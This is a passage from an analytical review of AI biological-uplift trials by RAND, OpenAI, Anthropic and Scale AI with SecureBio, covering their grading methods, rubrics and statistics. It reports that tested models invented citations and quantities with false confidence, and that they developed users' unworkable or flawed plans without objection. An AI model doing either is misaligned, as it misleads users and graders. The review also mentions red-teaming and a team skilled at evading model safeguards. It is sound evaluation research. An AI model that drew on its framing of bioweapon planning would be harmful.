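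Some of the errors were the kind usually expected of language models. One draft gave an onset time of 11 hours instead of 7, and another passage reversed the direction of a change. The model also wrote that effects grew with the dose when they did not, and described harmful effects that nobody had reported. It gave a "no observed adverse effect level", a safety threshold, for studies done outside a living organism, for which it was inappropriate.

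Yet the drafts scored much worse for completeness than for correctness. Correctness was above 89% in every section, but completeness in the toxicology sections was 32% for one application and 59% for the other. About 35% of the summaries lacked essential parts of the study design, such as the number of animals in each group. Every relevant summary omitted a required analysis of the prepared doses. Some passages used vague phrases like "at higher doses" where the reader needed a number.

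These omissions may have been hard to see because the drafts were three to five times as long as those of expert writers. They covered routine methods at length and the results too briefly. Five pages on an animal study look thorough even if they leave out the same things as an unaided novice's three sentences, where the gaps are obvious.

Eser and colleagues reported no critical errors in the drafts, which is hard to reconcile with their own definition. They had defined a critical error in advance as a misstatement or omission likely to change how regulators interpret safety, efficacy or compliance. They gave two examples, a wrongly attributed "no observed adverse effect level" and the omission of the required dose analysis, and the drafts contained both. A planning trial that counts critical failures could have the same problem if its graders treat a serious omission as something a later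 editor will fix.

The study also had only one scorer, and most of its researchers worked for or held shares in Takeda or the software's maker. Its percentages are therefore doubtful, but its list of errors is more reliable, because the companies had little reason to exaggerate their product's faults.

### From separate writers to a novice with a model

The models' 88 outputs with missing information and the students' six or seven missing elements out of ten are not directly comparable, because the number of omissions depends on how detailed the reference is. The students' graders looked for ten broad features of any good experiment, while the software checked the agents' work against a full molecular record. Almost any student's plan would have gaps if graders compared it with a complete laboratory protocol, and a current model would probably mention a control group and a large sample without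 being asked. A fair test of whether students and models make different errors would give both the same task and check their work against the same reference.

Even a fair comparison would not show what a novice and a model produce together. The model might supply the control group that the novice forgot, or it might build on the novice's mistake. If the student with the blood pressure drug had asked a chatbot to schedule doses for a young treatment group and an old control group, the chatbot could have complied and produced a detailed timetable for an experiment that could not separate the drug's effect from the effect of age. The novice can also create an omission by cutting a part of the model's complete answer that seemed unimportant.

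The models in these studies also had better instructions than a novice is likely to give. Poon and colleagues supplied the right documents and specified what the agents should return. In the study by Eser and colleagues, a regulatory writer and an engineer refined the prompts on ten reports before the main test. But a novice who asks the model "what have I forgotten?" might fill some of the gaps that a single draft leaves.

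These studies give only limited evidence of what graders notice. The students' raters worked from lists of known errors, software checked the sequencing protocols against a reference record, and the experts who reviewed the drug summaries were looking for weaknesses in AI writing. None of them had to judge a mix of aided and unaided plans without knowing which was which, so we can't tell whether a grader doing that would miss a wrong onset time more often than a missing control group.

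## The RAND and OpenAI planning studies of 2024

In January 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published a study in which experts graded work that people had done with and without a language model. Neither study found a statistically significant benefit, but both used models from the summer of 2023. Far better models have since replaced them, so the results are weak evidence about current models. In a later RAND publication, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that flawed safety assessments may have created a false sense of security. The two 2024 studies are still useful for understanding grading, because RAND reported what happened to the scores when graders conferred, and OpenAI scored accuracy and completeness separately.

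### Teams of attackers at RAND

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, had 45 researchers play attackers in teams of three. The main comparison used 12 of the 15 teams, three in each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a language model called LLM A, and one had the internet and another model, LLM B. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write an operation plan. A typical team was supposed to include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone used to language models, so the participants were not novices.

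Four biology experts graded every plan for biological feasibility, and four security experts graded it for operational feasibility. Both groups used a 9-point scale, where 1 meant catastrophic flaws and 9 meant none. The viability score was the geometric mean of the two scores (the square root of their product), so that a high score on one could not fully make up for a very low score on the other. One team scored 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology, so its viability score was 2.37, where a simple average would have given 2.88.

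| Average score | Internet only | With LLM A | With LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological feasibility | 4.13 | 3.63 | 3.13 |
| Operational feasibility | 3.06 | 3.94 | 2.81 |
| Viability | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher on viability than the internet-only teams, and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 87% of the time for LLM A and 25% of the time for LLM B. On average, the eight assisted teams scored 0.22 points lower than the internet-only teams. No plan reached the part of the scale labeled satisfactory, so a count of satisfactory plans would have been zero in both arms.

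With only four internet-only teams, one unusual team could change the result. The internet-only team in the fourth scenario spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise, and it got the lowest viability score of the four. Without that scenario, the assisted teams would have been 0.56 points behind instead of 0.22. Mouton and colleagues estimated that their study could detect a difference of about one point, and that it would need ten times as many teams to detect a difference of 0.22.

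### What happened when the graders conferred

The expert graders scored the plans on their own and then met for two days. For each plan, the grader with the lowest score explained that score, then the grader with the highest did the same, and the others added anything those two had missed. Everyone then submitted a final score. This is a version of the Delphi method, a structured way of pooling expert opinion.

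Scores fell by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues write that the graders mostly agreed from the start and made only modest changes. The drop may be modest on a 9-point scale, but it is over twice the measured difference between the assisted and unaided teams, and about as large as LLM B's apparent harm.

The most likely explanation is that graders reading alone missed flaws that their colleagues had noticed. Their initial agreement does not rule this out, because four experts can each find a different flaw, give the same score, and learn of the other three flaws only when they talk. But the most critical grader always spoke first, which may have led the others to lower their scores, and a meeting about a plan's feasibility may produce more objections than praise.

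The fall in scores when the graders met affects measured uplift only if it differed between the two arms, and Mouton and colleagues give only the overall average. If the assisted plans lost 0.7 points and the unaided plans 0.3, the assisted plans would have been 0.18 points ahead before the meeting and 0.22 behind after it. A trial with graders who worked alone would then have reported a small benefit instead of a small harm.

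To save time, Mouton and colleagues suggest that future graders discuss only the plans they score very differently. The Amazon trial by Gupta and colleagues used a similar rule for calling in another expert. The drawback is that nobody rechecks a plan if all its graders missed something and gave it similar scores.

### Differences between teams

RAND added three teams with other backgrounds to the third scenario, all with access to a model. Two "crimson" teams had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models. They scored 2.12 with LLM A and 1.25 with LLM B. A "black" team, skilled at getting around models' safeguards, scored 5.24. These scores differed by up to about four points, far more than the 0.22 associated with model access, and Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team probably mattered more than whether it had a model.

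The black team's score should be lowered, however. The team finished late, so only four experts graded its plan, and they did not go through the formal discussion. Subtracting half a point leaves about 4.7. That is still the highest score in the third scenario, but it is below the 5.11 of a team in the second, so the black team may have ranked first among all 15 only because of lenient grading. Judging from the chat logs and interviews, the team seems to have done well by reading published research carefully, with little help from the model, so its success is not evidence of uplift.

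The crimson teams were the closest to novices, but RAND had no crimson team with only the internet, so we can't tell whether the models helped these teams, misled them or made no difference. A reader pointed out the lack of an internet-only crimson team in the discussion of a forum post by Lizka (2024), *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*.

### OpenAI's scores for accuracy and completeness

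OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone worked alone on five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. A task typically took 20 to 30 minutes. Each task concerned a different agent and process, so that nobody could combine the answers into a usable plan.

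Experts scored the answers from 1 to 10 on several measures. Accuracy meant including all the key steps, and completeness meant including all the unwritten know-how needed to carry them out. Both therefore largely measure coverage, whereas Gupta and colleagues defined accuracy as the correctness of the steps. Correctness did count to some extent in OpenAI's scoring, because one sample criterion for accuracy was whether the participant had listed the correct components. But a wrong component and a missing one would both fail that criterion, so a low accuracy score could reflect either error.

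| Average gain with GPT-4, in points | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Experts | 0.88 | 0.82 |

Students gained more in completeness than in accuracy, which is weak evidence that GPT-4 helped them fill gaps without making their answers more correct. The two gains differ by only 0.16 points, and neither was statistically significant. Completeness and accuracy had different rubrics, so a point of one may not be equivalent to a point of the other. A student could also gain completeness by adding true details to steps that were already right. Experts gained slightly more in accuracy than in completeness.

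Length may explain some of the gain in completeness. OpenAI noticed that assisted answers tended to be longer and to contain more relevant details. It suggested that models write down everything relevant, while people searching the internet don't always record what they find, even when they think it is important. If so, the control arm left out some details that participants had found, and the completeness scores overstate how much more the assisted participants knew. Anyone following the control arm's written answers would still lack those details, though.

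Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The experts used a special version of GPT-4 that wrote longer lists than the standard version (18 items instead of 10 in one example). If longer answers mainly raised completeness, the experts' completeness should have risen more than their accuracy, but it did not. Comparing assisted and unaided answers of similar length would be a better test, and OpenAI called for more investigation.

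The two groups are also hard to compare because they used different versions of the model. The experts' special version answered dangerous questions without refusing, while the students' standard version refused at some point in about 10% of their conversations. The experts' larger gains could come from their training or from their more helpful model. In a later test, described in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI randomly assigned both experts and novices to the internet, the standard model or a version that did not refuse. It reported the results as pass rates, which give even less information about the kinds of error than separate scores do.

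### Points lost after a missed step

Under OpenAI's accuracy scoring, a participant who missed a preliminary step got no points for the more advanced steps in that part of the answer, because failure at a basic step would prevent success later. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objected that someone who made one early error and got everything else right would score about the same as someone who got nothing right. Walsh suggested looking for patterns in what steps people failed and why.

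The rule has a good rationale, since a plan with a fatal gap at the start is not workable however good the rest is. In this respect it resembles the counts of critical failures in some later trials. But it also makes a false pass on an early step much more valuable. Suppose a task has five steps worth two points each:

| Answer | Simple point score | Score if a missed first step cancels the rest |
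|---|---|---|
| First step missing, the rest correct | 8 | 0 |
| First step invented and wrong, but accepted by the grader | 10 | 10 |
| First step invented and wrong, and caught by the grader | 8 | 0 |

None of these answers would work. The grader's mistake changes the score by two points under simple point scoring, but by ten under the cancellation rule. The rule will inflate measured uplift if assisted answers contain more invented early steps and graders miss them. It will hide uplift if the model supplies many correct later steps but leaves out the first one, because the participant gets no credit for the later steps.

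To try to prevent such mistakes, OpenAI had an expert with a PhD in virology grade the answers without being told whether a model had helped. A second expert confirmed the scores, and a language model checked them again. RAND's experts instead scored each plan independently before comparing their reasons. Someone asked to confirm an existing score may look less carefully for new flaws. OpenAI did not report how many scores changed during these checks, so there is no figure to compare with RAND's drop of half a point.

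The studies also shared a contractor, the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific. It supplied 18 of the 45 participants and two of the eight graders in RAND's study. It also wrote the tasks and rubrics for OpenAI's study and provided the expert graders. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, pointed out that the same firm had worked on most studies of this kind. If its experts tended to overlook certain errors, the two studies could agree and still both miss them.

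### Was there an effect?

The sharpest dispute was over OpenAI's statistics. Running many tests will produce some apparently significant results by chance, so OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, for example, the threshold falls to 0.5%. None of OpenAI's results met the corrected threshold, but the company acknowledged in a footnote that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested nothing else.

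Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction was inappropriate because the study had one obvious question, whether the model makes people more accurate. His view is reasonable, but OpenAI measured five outcomes, and singling out the most favorable one afterwards would bring back the problem the correction is meant to prevent. Marcus proposed a larger study of experts with a single test chosen in advance.

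Marcus also noted that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen one time in 32 if each task were a separate coin flip. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the assisted group happened to include more skilled biologists, it would tend to do better on every one. On one task, four of 25 assisted experts scored at least 8 out of 10, compared with one of 25 unaided experts, and Marcus described this as a fourfold increase in success. But if the model made no difference and five of the 50 experts would have reached that score anyway, at least four of the five would land in the assisted group about 17% of the time. OpenAI also counted only a score of 10 as successful completion.

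OpenAI had its own doubts about relying on statistical significance, because standard methods guard mainly against false alarms, and in a test for dangerous capabilities, missing a real effect could be much worse. It also warned that it could detect only very large effects with its sample, and that its students were more educated and experienced than it had intended.

Walsh made a similar point about both studies, arguing that the same differences in score could have been significant with more participants. Walsh also thought RAND had overstated its result by announcing that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, when it had tested only planning. Small samples are still common. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned with either Beam or another model, Kimi K3. The difference was not significant and one result was an outlier.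 The developers nevertheless concluded that neither model offers material uplift, which a trial that small cannot establish.

### Which errors the studies recorded

Neither study counted omissions, vague steps, fabrications or quantitative errors. RAND's scale measured how serious a plan's flaws were, but not what kind they were. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that two plans could both score 4.00 for very different reasons, and recommended finer criteria. Although all the plans failed, Walsh likewise wanted researchers to compare why. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* later recommended studying how uplift works instead of focusing mainly on significance.

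RAND described the errors in one plan, written by the team with LLM A in the third scenario. Graders found that the biological part lacked details and that the details it did contain were confusing or wrong. The plan therefore had both faults, although under the hypothesis each should appear in a different arm. The graders gave it 1.25 for biology, the lowest biological score of all 15 plans. It is unclear whether the wrong details came from the model, because LLM A refused many detailed questions and the teams using it often went back to searching the internet.

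LLM B answered more freely, but its teams scored lower. Mouton and colleagues suggested that the teams may have copied false information without checking it, or may have lost time checking. One LLM B team said it was getting the information it needed, but then scored 1.98, the lowest of the 12 main teams. Another found that it had to check more facts the longer it used the model. These remarks suggest that the model's errors may have reached some plans and lowered their scores, but RAND did not trace any particular error from a chat to a plan and its score.

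OpenAI looked for patterns in 20 answers and the conversations behind them, half from students and half from experts. The experts' version of GPT-4 gave more figures than the standard version and cited sources more readily, but some of those sources did not exist. OpenAI had warned participants about this during their training. It did not report how many of the nonexistent sources appeared in the experts' answers, or whether the graders looked them up.

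## Anthropic's trials, scored by points and by critical failures

In many of Anthropic's planning trials, graders have added up points for what a plan gets right and counted its critical failures, or fatal errors. In several trials, access to Claude roughly doubled point scores or raised them further, but Anthropic has not reported any plan without a critical failure.

### Novices in May 2025

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a document on the models' abilities and safety tests, describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten novices had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The control arm had only basic internet resources, while the assisted groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a rubric covering the key steps.

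| Group | Average score | Ratio to control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Every participant's plan had critical failures, so a count of workable plans would have been zero in all three groups and shown no uplift. Yet the Opus 4 group scored two and a half times as many points as the control group.

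Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. No model could have reached 5 in this trial, because the control group averaged 25% and even perfect scores in the assisted group would have given a ratio of 4. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but too close to it for Anthropic to rule out a dangerous level of help. Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards, which it describes as a precaution.

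The ratio of 2.53 is fragile. If the control arm had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been 2.8. If the ± figures are standard deviations, which Anthropic does not specify, the ratio's 95% confidence interval with groups of nine would be about 1.8 to 3.6. If graders gave a tenth of the Opus 4 group's points for invented values that nobody checked, its average should have been about 57% and the ratio 2.3. The rubric also changed between rounds of testing, and Anthropic reports an uplift of 1.53 for an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, under Deloitte's updated version.

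### Biologists with PhDs

Anthropic's later trials recruited people with PhD-level training in biology, who were novices only in that they had no expertise in weapons or biodefense. They had to write a complete laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus that is difficult to make. Deloitte designed the trial and its rubric, which has 96 points and lists 18 critical failures.

The results come from Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026).

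| Model | Average point score (out of 1) | Average critical failures (out of 18) | Assisted participants | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 8.36 | – | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668, later given as 0.61 | 5.8, later given as 5.6 | 10 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.52 | 6.6 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | 4.3 | 12 | 3 |

The control arm had 11 people in the Opus 4.5 trial and six in the trial of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. In both trials, participants had 16 hours to work, spread over the days shown.

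Before the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic registered two results that would count as important signs of growing capability: an average point score more than twice the control arm's, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures. Opus 4.5 users just missed the first threshold, scoring 1.97 times the control arm's average, and missed the second with an average of 5.8 critical failures. Anthropic acknowledges that even one critical failure would probably make a protocol useless.

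The near miss depended on the control arm's score. The published scores and ratios imply that the control arm averaged about 0.34 in the Opus 4.5 trial and 0.27 in the Opus 4 trial, where people had half as many days. Anthropic correctly compared each assisted group with the control arm from the same trial. Dividing the Opus 4.5 score by the control score from the Opus 4 trial would have given a ratio of 2.4. Three months later, Anthropic gave the Opus 4.5 score as 0.61 without explaining the change. If the control score in that trial stayed the same, the ratio falls to 1.8.

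The two scales can also give different measures of how much better one model is than another. Opus 4.6 users scored barely higher than Opus 4 users (0.52 against 0.50), but they made about a fifth fewer critical failures. The results can differ this way because a fatal mistake loses no more points than a trivial one. If each critical failure took one point off, a plan with all 18 would still score 78 out of 96, or 81%.

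In February 2026, after consulting experts, Anthropic lowered the threshold for critical failures from 4.5 to 1.8. It considered the new figure more representative of the bottlenecks people face in trying to carry out a complex protocol. The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, which missed both thresholds, but Mythos Preview, with 4.3 failures, would have met the old one.

Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols on its own, using additional software tools. These averaged 4.0 critical failures, compared with 4.3 for the biologists who used the model, and all five scored at least as well as the median biologist. Five runs are too few to show that the biologists made the plans worse. But the biologists evidently did not remove many of the model's critical failures, and most of those in the assisted plans may have come from the model.

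### The chance of a faultless plan

An average number of failures does not show how often someone would write a plan with none. A simple model gives a rough idea. Suppose each of the 18 failures is equally likely and occurs independently of the others. If plans average k failures, the chance that a plan avoids all of them is

> (1 − k/18)¹⁸

| Average failures (k) | Source of the figure | Chance of a faultless plan |
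|---|---|---|
| 8.4 | Opus 4 | 0.001% |
| 5.8 | Opus 4.5 | 0.09% |
| 4.5 | Old threshold | 0.6% |
| 4.3 | Mythos Preview | 0.7% |
| 1.8 | New threshold | 15% |

Plans made with Mythos Preview average only about a quarter fewer critical failures than plans made with Opus 4.5. On these assumptions, though, a plan with no critical failures is eight times as likely, at about one in 140 instead of about one in 1,100.

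A trial with ten participants is too small to detect such a gain. The chance that at least one of the ten would write a faultless plan is about 7% with Mythos Preview and 1% with Opus 4.5, so either trial would almost always end with none. Anthropic would need about 400 participants for a 95% chance of seeing even one at the Mythos Preview rate. The count of critical failures is therefore much more informative than the count of workable plans, even though workable plans are what matter.

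Small grading errors greatly change the estimated chance of a faultless plan. If graders overlooked one in five of the critical failures in the Mythos Preview plans, the true average was about 5.4 critical failures per plan and the chance of a faultless plan was 0.17%, less than a quarter of the apparent chance.

The formula can produce absurd ratios. *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of the April card, gives the control arm's average as 11.6 critical failures. With that average, the formula gives an unaided biologist a chance of one in 120 million and makes the uplift from Mythos Preview almost 900,000-fold. That figure is not credible, because it comes almost entirely from the assumption that the failures are independent. The assumption is doubtful for two reasons, which have opposite effects on the estimate.

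Someone who misunderstands the procedure will probably make several related mistakes, while a careful participant may avoid most of them. Faultless plans would then be more common than the formula implies. For example, if half the participants averaged one failure and the other half averaged 7.6, the overall average would still be 4.3, but about 18% of the plans would be faultless.

The failures also differ in how hard they are to avoid. If the model reliably got the same four things wrong, and its users never noticed, every assisted plan would have at least four critical failures, however many people took part.

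The April results look more like this second case. The best plan written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, and at most two of the 12 plans had fewer than four. The formula predicts about four such plans. The five protocols that the model wrote alone were also close together, with three to five critical failures each. This is weak evidence, since chance alone would produce two or fewer plans with under four critical failures about one time in six.

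Anthropic does not report how often each of the 18 failures occurred, although that would help predict the effect of a better model. If the same four failures recur in every plan, a model that learned to avoid those four would cut the average to 0.3 failures per plan and raise the share of plans with no failures from zero to about three quarters. If the failures differ from plan to plan, successive improvements will raise that share gradually.

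### More points, but no plan likely to succeed

Anthropic's other trials with human participants had similar results. For the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic gave 20 people with PhDs in molecular biology up to 20 hours to write reports on new biological workflows. Those with a model scored about twice as high as those without. Several experts graded each report independently, and they did not broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to succeed. Anthropic had registered in advance that it would look for both a significant difference between the groups and at least some participants who fully succeeded, so the doubling alone did not meet its standard.

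In a trial for the April card, ten PhD-level biologists used Mythos Preview for up to 16 hours to plan a biological catastrophe. External graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and much improved by the model. Even the highest-rated plans had technical gaps that specialists could spot by inspection, so a suitable expert could catch at least some of the fatal errors in assisted plans.

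In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 described a similar exercise with five teams of three. Each team had a biologist with a PhD, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but stress-testing revealed critical gaps in every plan.

Specialists who tested the same model rated the plans they had developed with it as largely feasible. Their plans may well have been better than the teams', because an expert can correct the model's mistakes. But the specialists were rating their own work, and someone who misses an error while writing a plan will probably miss it again when rating the plan, so their ratings are likely to be too high.

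### The errors that experts described

The counts of critical failures do not distinguish between omissions, invented values and arithmetic slips. Anthropic's 2026 cards describe the kinds of error that experts noticed, but not how often each kind occurred. Most of these observations come from red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model for dangerous abilities and weaknesses.

Experts who tested Mythos Preview cited needless complexity more consistently than any other weakness. The model tended to propose elaborate approaches rather than simpler, more practical ones. According to Anthropic, one evaluator reported that it had suggested incorrect technical solutions that would "actually guarantee failure". Reviewers of Mythos 5 also complained of needless complexity. An overcomplicated plan can be free of omissions, vague steps, fabrications and quantitative errors, but its extra steps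 create more chances for something to go wrong. A rubric that gives points for coverage might even reward those steps.

The graders of the ten catastrophe plans independently noticed cases in which Mythos Preview had developed a user's unworkable idea in detail without questioning it. Anthropic reports that an external team found Mythos 5 often detected a scientific flaw in a request and carried out the request anyway. In a point-scored trial, some of the detail the model adds could earn credit even though the idea cannot work.

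Claude Mythos 5.1 showed signs of improvement. For its September 2026 card, Anthropic had some of its own science fellows try to plan an attack with the model. They found that it pushed back on weak ideas and helped them sort good options from bad ones. Other testers still found its first plans too optimistic.

Chemists had to check Mythos 5's arithmetic by hand, including its calculations of how much of each substance a reaction needs. Biologists also found occasional outright errors in such calculations, some of which would have been catastrophic if unchecked. The model's estimates of the same quantity varied between sessions, so a grader or careful user can expose a number that has no firm basis by asking the same question twice. Mythos 5.1 sometimes got quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more.

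**Invented values and sources.** Mythos 5 stated derived quantities with the same confidence whether it had found them in a source, interpolated them or made them up. According to Anthropic, the only way to tell was to derive them again independently, which makes these hidden errors in the strictest sense. Experts caught both Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5 making up citations, although those who tested Mythos 5 found its citations more accurate than those of earlier models. Some of the figures Mythos 5.1 supplied proved to be guesses.

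Mythos 5 also produced omissions and vague steps, which the hypothesis attributes to unaided novices. Its biology protocols stayed superficial until an expert refined them, and its instructions for larger-scale chemistry were so general that only a trained chemist could have carried them out. The plans that Anthropic's fellows wrote with Mythos 5.1 had significant gaps in their protocols and practical arrangements, and received only marginal ratings for feasibility.

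In a harmless example from Anthropic's own work, one polished document contained several kinds of error. An employee asked Mythos Preview for a tutorial on adapting a set of programming techniques to a different computer chip, and the model produced a long web page with interactive figures. The employee found that the page's central argument did not apply to the company's systems and that another claim was wrong. When asked for a "triple-check", the model found four more mistakes, including a function it had invented and a diagram with its stages in the wrong order. It usually reached the right answer once someone questioned a claim, but it had not checked its claims before writing them.

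### What the raters could see

Several people who tested Mythos Preview independently concluded that it helps most where the user knows least. One expert cautioned that they might have this impression partly because errors are harder to recognize outside one's own field. A virologist can spot a bad step in virology but may accept an equally bad one in engineering, and so rate the model as more helpful there. This would distort measured uplift by making it look largest in the areas the rater understands least.

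Almost every part of the plan is outside a novice's field, so a novice's own opinion of how much the model helped is weak evidence. For the same reason, a trial's graders need expertise in every part of the plan. A panel of only virologists could misjudge the sections on logistics or equipment, as a novice would.

An automated test in the June card shows how a rubric that rewards detail can lower the scores of shorter answers. In the test, a model designs a long procedure, and Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable. Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below Mythos Preview at 0.81 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.82. Mythos 5's answers were typically shorter than those of Opus 4.7 and often skipped small steps that earn credit under the rubric. Anthropic did not think the lower score reflected a true loss of ability.

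Anthropic may be right, since an experienced biologist would fill in small steps without being told. But for a novice following the answer as written, a skipped step could be a real omission. The same score can therefore understate a model's usefulness to an expert while being fair about its usefulness to a beginner. In a trial with people, a rubric like this would favor the arm that wrote more.

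Human grading has problems too. One test in the May 2025 card had 33 questions about biological weapons, and external experts marked the answers by hand, with a separate rubric for each question. Opus 4 beat the human experts on 17 questions, and the weaker Sonnet 3.7 had beaten them on 18. Anthropic considered the scores unreliable because people had graded them. It gave no such warning about the uplift trial in the same card, although experts graded that too and had to judge whole plans instead of answers to single questions. The card does not report how often the trial's graders agreed or whether they knew which arm each plan came from.

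### From counts of failures to expert impressions

Anthropic's list of tests for Mythos 5 in June does not include the virology protocol trial. In two more cards that summer, Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 gave only limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, and treated Claude Opus 5 as able to help people with basic technical training make known ones. For human testers, the September card reports expert ratings and comparisons between teams, but no count of critical failures to compare with the earlier 4.3.

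The ratings are experts' opinions of the model's help, on a scale from 0 (no more useful than textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). There was no control arm for comparison. Three chemists rated Mythos 5.1. Two gave it a 3, meaning comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. The average is 2, a score none of them gave. With so few raters, replacing one of them could change the conclusion.

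The September card also covers a harmless planning exercise, in which five biologists with PhDs each worked with someone skilled at using language models. The teams had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant diseases. Their teams scored slightly higher than the others, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs. In Anthropic's earlier run of the exercise with Mythos 5, two of the three teams without a specialist outscored all three teams with one.

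Anthropic and the firm that ran the exercise concluded that the model largely makes up for missing expertise. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit the possibility that the graders missed errors only a specialist would avoid. The specialists noticed at least one problem the model had not mentioned, a trade-off between genes that act on connected biological pathways. Neither exercise had a control arm. Checking the plans against a list of known errors would help decide between the two explanations.

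*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), an outside commentary on the September card, describes Anthropic's tests for the most dangerous biological abilities as having drifted from formal tests to "largely vibe checks". It attributes this to models repeatedly reaching the top of the formal tests, and to the remaining tests not being very precise. The criticism is fair for the ratings, but it would not apply to the virology protocol trial, which was formal and still left models plenty of room to improve, since even Mythos Preview was far from the threshold of 1.8 failures.

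### Errors in the control arm

Anthropic described the control arms' errors in much less detail. In a chemistry trial for the June card, seven chemists with PhDs worked with Mythos 5 and three worked with only the internet. Anthropic lists eight weaknesses that red-teamers and participants noticed in the model's work, including the arithmetic errors and invented quantities. All it reports about the three unaided chemists is that the model gave significant uplift over them. They may have made arithmetic errors too, or copied wrong values from websites. Without a list of their mistakes, the cards cannot show that fabrications and wrong numbers were more common in assisted plans.

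The virology trial gives no breakdown of critical failures by type for either arm, but its totals limit how much of the difference between the arms grading errors could explain. If the control arm did average 11.6 critical failures, the model prevented far more than it introduced, unless graders missed most of those in the assisted plans. The real averages would be equal if graders had missed 63% of the critical failures in assisted plans and caught every one in the control arm.

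Some of the evaluators studied by Wen and colleagues accepted more than 63% of a model's wrong answers, but they were working in a hurry. Deloitte's graders had a list of 18 specific failures to look for. The graders could have missed enough failures to exaggerate the benefit, but probably not enough to account for all of it.

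## The Scale AI and SecureBio trial, marked against answer keys

Researchers can avoid lenient grading by asking questions that have known answers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) used such questions for most of a trial by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. The 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology tasks at a computer. Those in the assisted arm could use several models at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from partway through, Claude Opus 4, all of which are now well out of date.

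Ten participants with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology answered written questions over two months, alternating between the two arms. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, could program in Python, and typically did one long task each, in one arm only. Participants counted as novices if they reported little or no experience of complex biological experiments, although one in the control arm mentioned drawing on past laboratory work.

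Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as controls (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer. The share of right answers was about 5% for controls and just over 17% for novices with models, or roughly three and a half times as high.

| Average score | Internet only | With models | Experts | Models alone |
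|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% (best) |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% (best) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8% | – | 21.1% (best) |
| ABC-Bench, DNA fragment task | 16.7% | 77.8% | – | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |

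Assisted novices beat the experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. The experts could search the internet but not use a model, and they had 15 to 30 minutes per question. Novices had up to an hour and a half for the same kind of question, so some of their lead may come from the extra time.

### Fixed answers and long answers

The eight task sets differ in how much room they leave for a grader's judgment.

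| Task set | Tasks | What participants submit | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three capabilities tests | 140 | Every correct statement from a list | Answer key |
| LAB-Bench | 28 | One option | Answer key |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 18 | One option or a short answer | Known answer |
| World Class Biology | 20 | Free text | Must-have and must-not-have criteria |
| ABC-Bench | 3 | Code or DNA designs | A program with preset criteria |
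| Long-Form Virology | 1 | A design in six parts | Rubric |

A novice who ticks a wrong statement because a model made up a convincing reason for it gets no credit under an answer key. The assisted arm's large gains on the keyed tests therefore cannot come from graders who liked the style of its answers. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* makes the related argument that automatically graded questions are the only biorisk tests in current use with clearly interpretable results.

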